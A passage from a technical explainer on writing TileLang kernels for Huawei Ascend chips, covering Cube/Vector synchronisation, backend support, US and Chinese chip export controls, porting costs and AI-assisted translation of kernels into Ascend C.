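| Registers | L0A, L0B and L0C buffers |

Here is the earlier matrix multiplication rewritten in the style of tile-ai's basic example, without the ReLU step:

```python
with T.Kernel(64, is_npu=True) as (cid, _):
    by, bx = cid // 8, cid % 8
    A_tile = T.alloc_L1((128, 32), "float16")
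    B_tile = T.alloc_L1((32, 128), "float16")
    total = T.alloc_L0C((128, 128), "float")
    with T.Scope("C"):
        for k in T.serial(32):
            T.copy(A[by * 128, k * 32], A_tile)
            T.copy(B[k * 32, bx * 128], B_tile)
            T.barrier_all()
            T.gemm_v0(A_tile, B_tile, total, init=(k == 0))
            T.barrier_all()
        T.copy(total, C[by * 128, bx * 128])
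```

The method and tile sizes are the same, but only the three `T.copy` lines carry over unchanged. The programmer now numbers the 64 blocks in a single sequence and works out each block's row and column. The input tiles go in the L1 buffer and the running totals in L0C. `T.Scope("C")` assigns the work to a Cube core, and `init` replaces the line that set the totals to zero.

The main difference in the loop is the barriers, which make the core wait until both tiles have arrived, and then wait again until the multiplication has finished. This is safe but slow, because loading and computing never overlap. In tile-ai's high-performance version, the programmer overlaps the two with 24 instructions that set a flag or wait for one. That version also adds L0A and L0B buffers, specifies data layouts, and launches only 20 blocks, each working through many tiles.

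Operations that combine matrix and vector work need more changes. On the A2 and A3, Cube and Vector cores exchange data through global memory and its cache. In tile-ai's attention example, a Cube core multiplies two tiles and copies the scores to global memory. The Vector cores then copy them into their own buffers for the next step. A GPU kernel can keep those scores in registers, so a line-by-line copy of it would omit the transfer through global memory, which is the step that matters most for speed on Ascend.

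The adapter has two modes for handling this. In Expert mode, the programmer assigns each part of the kernel to Cube or Vector cores and writes the signals between them. In Developer mode, the compiler divides the work and adds the signals. The adapter also accepts `T.Parallel` and `T.Pipelined`, so a Developer-mode kernel can look much more like the GPU original.

### The native backend and the separate adapters

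TileLang's main repository includes a native backend for the Ascend 950. Its compiler schedules operations and inserts synchronisation automatically, which should remove much of the work in the A2 and A3 example. Users still have to build the backend from source and install Huawei's CANN.

Even with a native backend, one kernel may not run well on every chip. TileKernels has a second backend for Ascend and selects it automatically at runtime. Developers can call the same Python functions on both chips, but DeepSeek's engineers had to build the Ascend backend, with Huawei's help. DeepGEMM and DeepEP have separate repositories for Ascend.

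Support for other chips varies, according to TileLang's current list:

| Hardware | TileLang support |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Primary backend |
| AMD GPUs, Huawei Ascend 950, Apple silicon | Supported in the main repository |
| CPUs, WebGPU | Experimental, in the main repository |
| Huawei Ascend A2 and A3, MetaX, Moore Threads, Hygon, Sunrise | Separate adapters |
| Cambricon | None |

The separate adapters follow their own release schedules and can fall behind. Moore Threads based its April adapter on TileLang 0.1.8, although version 0.1.9 had come out two days before the company announced the adapter. The current TileKernels requires TileLang 0.1.15 or later, and its documentation lists only CUDA and the Ascend 950 as backends.

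## How far does TileLang loosen CUDA lock-in under export controls?

TileLang makes it easier to write kernels for a new chip, but kernels are only one of the things that tie a company to Nvidia. Chinese companies are now paying to replace the others too, mainly because they can no longer count on getting Nvidia's chips.

### Which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can get

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it eased its policy on the H200, a powerful Hopper-generation chip, by starting to review export applications individually. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals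 for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped".

Beijing has kept most H200s out because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It grants import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licences allow each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these must stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting approval.

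On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing may be more lenient about the RTX PRO 5500, a chip for high-end professional computers. China's industry ministry told some companies in September that it intends to approve purchases, according to The Information, as cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Some industry executives expect the chip to fall outside the US restrictions.

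Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

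The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. ChinaTechNews.com's *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has since told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

### Why porting is worth its cost

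Most of the work of porting a kernel is done once for each type of chip, and every chip of that type can then run it. A company that can buy Nvidia chips freely will port its kernels only if other chips are cheap enough for the savings to cover the cost of porting. A company that can't buy Nvidia chips freely has to port its kernels or accept less computing power.

That shortage already affects Chinese AI companies. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the start-up Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI has warned that losing access to foreign data centres could increase the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

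For a large buyer, porting software costs little compared with the chips. DeepSeek has reportedly ordered $2.56 billion worth of Ascend chips. Suppose it employed 100 engineers for a year to port its software, at $300,000 each. The $30 million cost would pay for itself if their work made the chips just over 1 percent more productive. A company with a few hundred chips can't spread the cost over so many, and it gains more from kernels that DeepSeek and others publish for free.

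A company whose kernels run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips can also adjust to changes in which chips it can buy without starting a new software project each time. For example, the US began licensing H200 sales in January, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may redirect up to half of its budget for buying and renting them, according to AsiaOne. The money will go to several kinds of chip. Tencent buys from Huawei and Enflame, Alibaba has a chip unit called T-Head, and ByteDance uses its own chips as well as Huawei's and Cambricon's.

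This variety makes a shared kernel language more valuable, because each new type of chip would otherwise need its own version of every kernel. But Huawei is the only one of these suppliers on TileLang's list of supported hardware.

### The layers of lock-in

TileLang affects some parts of Nvidia's software advantage much more than others:

| Layer | On Nvidia | On Ascend | Effect of TileLang |
|---|---|---|---|
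| Kernels | CUDA | Ascend C | Large: one language for both, though kernels may need changes |
| Vendor libraries | cuBLAS and others | CANN libraries | Partial: developers can write replacements |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL | Little |
| Frameworks and tools | PyTorch, Nvidia's debuggers and profilers | PyTorch through CANN, Huawei's tools | Little |
| Trained engineers | Many know CUDA | Fewer know Ascend C | Partial: less code to learn, but the hardware still matters |

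TileLang's compiler reduces the work of supporting a new chip. *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an article from the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, explains that the compiler separates the code for each chip from the general code that compiles, loads and launches kernels. To add a chip, developers write only the code for its instructions, hardware limits and optimisations. For Ascend, this code translates TileLang into Ascend C operations.

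TileLang kernels on Ascend still depend on Huawei's software, just as those on Nvidia's chips depend on CUDA. A company that moves its kernels to TileLang can choose more easily between the two suppliers, but it still relies on whichever one it chooses.

Communication between chips is a good example of what TileLang leaves in place. In training, each chip typically processes different examples and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's weights. The chips then have to add up their gradients, an operation called all-reduce. In a common method, the chips form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With N chips and a gradient of size S, each chip sends

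$$\text{data sent per chip} = \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,S$$

With eight chips and a 20 GB gradient, each chip sends 35 GB in every training step. A communication library determines which chip sends which piece of the gradient, when, and over which connection. The best plan depends on how the chips are wired. An ordinary TileLang kernel runs on one chip, so it doesn't describe that wiring.

Nvidia's library for communication between chips is NCCL, and Huawei's is HCCL. According to 雷峰网, they differ in programming interfaces, performance and fault handling, so engineers can't simply swap one for the other. Mistakes can also be hard to notice. If a faulty all-reduce left out one chip's gradient, training would continue without an error message but update the model with the wrong gradient.

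Engineers' experience with CUDA also takes time to replace. Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *AscendCraft* that there are few public examples of kernels for chips like Ascend, and little documentation. TileLang shortens the code, but programmers still have to learn the hardware.

### The case for a quick switch

DeepSeek presents TileLang as the starting point for independence from Nvidia. In a statement quoted in The News International's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to build AI chip programming tools* (2026), the company said the first priority in building an independent software ecosystem is a high-level language that is easy to use but can still reach the hardware's full performance. It added that TileLang "was created precisely to meet this need". This account of TileLang's origin is doubtful, since the 2025 paper was about control and speed on Nvidia and AMD chips, but the language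 can still serve this purpose now.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that training models on Huawei's or other Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and "must succeed", according to a report by The Information that 雷峰网 cites. Liang believes that Chinese chips will eventually be among the world's best and that DeepSeek should adapt to them early.

Optimists argue that Chinese developers could rebuild what they need from Nvidia's ecosystem within a few years, because a high-level language makes kernels short and AI can write much of the code. The main limit on this plan would then be how many chips China can make.

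Shan and Patel, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, are also optimistic. In October 2026 they described Huawei's software ecosystem as already mature and predicted that DeepSeek would probably rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. They think the two companies need each other, because Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips on and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs.

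Their forecast is plausible for DeepSeek, which has excellent kernel engineers and direct help from Huawei. It is weaker evidence about other companies, which have neither. It also rests partly on political pressure to build a fully Chinese system, so DeepSeek could switch even if Nvidia's software were still better. DeepSeek could also come to rely mainly on Huawei by moving most of its inference (running finished models for users) to Huawei's chips while still training its largest models on Nvidia's.

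### How well do kernels carry over?

The best evidence on moving kernels between very different chips comes from Triton. *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta moved 16 Triton kernels from GPUs to its own AI chip, MTIA-2i, which, like Ascend, has separate units for matrix multiplication and vector arithmetic. The kernels ranged from simple data rearrangements to versions of fused attention.

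Eleven of the 16 kernels were directly portable and fast enough for their intended use, though some needed edits because they relied on behaviour that Triton doesn't guarantee. When a kernel skips elements beyond the edge of a matrix, some GPU backends fill the gaps with zeros, but Meta's backend left them uninitialised. This produced wrong results, and some kernels accessed the wrong places in memory because they used those values as indices. The fixes also worked on GPUs.

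The other five kernels needed rewriting, though three needed only minor changes. Of those three, two calculated memory addresses in a way that prevented fast transfers, and one needed an explicit conversion between number formats. The remaining two were complex and needed different optimisation strategies on Meta's chip. Complex kernels like these often matter most for a model's speed.

Before any kernel could run, Meta's engineers also had to write a Triton compiler for the chip from scratch and add features to the language. The GEMM kernels that reached more than 80 percent of the chip's theoretical speed used those features, so they are not portable in the same way as the 11.

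TileLang kernels will probably need more changes than Triton kernels. Meta's compiler could assign each tile to a level of memory automatically, but in TileLang the programmer chooses the level, and a good choice for an Nvidia GPU may not suit Ascend. Exposing more of the hardware also risks making a language too hard to use. Meta's earlier low-level language, KNYFE, matched expert C++ code, but it was too difficult for all but the most experienced programmers, and Meta abandoned it for Triton.

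Even chips with the same name can need different tuning. Shan and Patel found that the Ascend 950 comes in many variants, which differ in number of cores and amount of memory and cache. Many chips and memory stacks fall short of the full specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lower versions.

In tests on a chip variant with 56 Vector cores, a small memory-reading program took 182 nanoseconds with 56 blocks but 391 with 64, which suggests that the last eight blocks had to wait for a second round. A variant with 64 Vector cores could run all 64 blocks at once. A developer who tunes a kernel on one variant may therefore need to change the number of blocks, and perhaps the tile sizes, for another.

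### Could AI translate the kernels instead?

AI can now do some of the rewriting and tuning, and it doesn't necessarily need TileLang. Wen and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Huawei, built a system in which an AI model first writes a kernel in a small language that resembles Triton, then translates it into Ascend C in up to four steps. After each step, a compiler checks the code and the model corrects any errors.

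They tested the system on 52 kernels on an Ascend 910B2:

| Result | Share of kernels |
|---|---|
| Compiled | 98.1% |
| Gave correct results | 90.4% |
| At least 80% as fast as PyTorch | 57.7% |
| At least as fast as PyTorch | 46.2% |

The comparison is with PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operations one at a time, so the AI could gain speed just by fusing them. All five optimiser kernels, which update a model's weights during training, matched or beat PyTorch's speed, but none of the 11 kernels for reductions (such as sums) and pooling reached 80 percent of it.

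Wen and colleagues left out matrix multiplication and convolution, the heaviest arithmetic in AI models, because the programming interfaces for Ascend's Cube cores are either very complex or too different from the rest of Ascend C.

When Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote Ascend C directly, it got only 13.0 percent of the same benchmark's kernels right. The gap suggests that an intermediate language helps, but the system also gave its model expert-written examples and compiler feedback. Today's models write code much better, so the 13 percent figure is a poor guide to how well they can write Ascend C directly.

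Wen and colleagues also tested the system on two operations from DeepSeek V4's mHC component. It produced correct kernels in a single pass, and they ran 6.6 and 3.0 times as fast as PyTorch. An experienced developer, with help from AI, then raised the speedups to as much as 15.9 and 7.2 times within a day.

AI translation would therefore weaken kernel-level lock-in even if TileLang didn't exist. A company could keep its CUDA code, ask an AI model for an Ascend C version, and compare their results. As models improve, an intermediate language like TileLang may offer less of an advantage.

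TileLang would still make kernels easier to maintain. Separate CUDA and Ascend C versions of a kernel can diverge, and engineers have to check both after every change. A short TileLang kernel is easier for people to review and gives an AI model less code to get wrong. TileLang and AI code generation also work well together, since a model can write TileLang kernels and adapt them to each chip.

AI could help with the other layers too, but they are harder to test. An engineer can check a kernel on one chip by comparing its output with a trusted version. Some errors in communication between chips appear only when thousands run together, so finding them takes a large cluster, and Chinese companies are short of those.

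### Chip supply and training

Portable software only helps a company that can get other chips to run it on. According to AsiaOne, Chinese chip production can't keep up with demand, and SMIC, the country's top chip manufacturer, has faced limits on expanding its output. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign manufacturers. TSMC, the world's largest, has suspended some of their advanced orders and is generally steering them towards much older production processes. Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI is expected to slow, so they are not replacing every lost Nvidia chip with a Chinese one.

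According to 雷峰网, the export controls that push DeepSeek towards Ascend also limit how fast Huawei can expand production of the Ascend 950. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that DeepSeek has ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, at a cost of $2.56 billion, for a data centre under construction in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia.

The price fits an order of 160,000 chips much better than the 16,000 that some accounts report. It works out to $16,000 per chip for the larger order but $160,000 per chip for the smaller one, which is several times the usual price of an H200. The smaller figure may come from a translation error, because 160,000 is written "16万" in Chinese, where 万 means ten thousand.

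Deliveries were due to start no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, so a large part of the order probably hasn't arrived. DeepSeek runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s, so it already has some, but that doesn't show how much of this order has been delivered.

The new chips are mainly for inference. At the end of September, 雷峰网 reported that DeepSeek still trained mainly on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek could also have done smaller training runs on Ascend, but Liang's description of Ascend training as a bet suggests that training a flagship model there was still a goal.

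Inference is easier to move than training because a small group of chips can serve each request, and a failure affects only some users. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. DeepSeek has Ascend versions of its TileLang training kernels, but it still has to replace its training code's calls to Nvidia's libraries, switch from NCCL to HCCL, and show that the whole system gives reliable results.

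Better kernels can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If 160,000 chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, kernels that raised this to 45 percent would add as much computing power as 80,000 more chips. TileLang can help achieve such gains if it lets engineers tune more kernels in the same time. Faster kernels help less, though, when chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.
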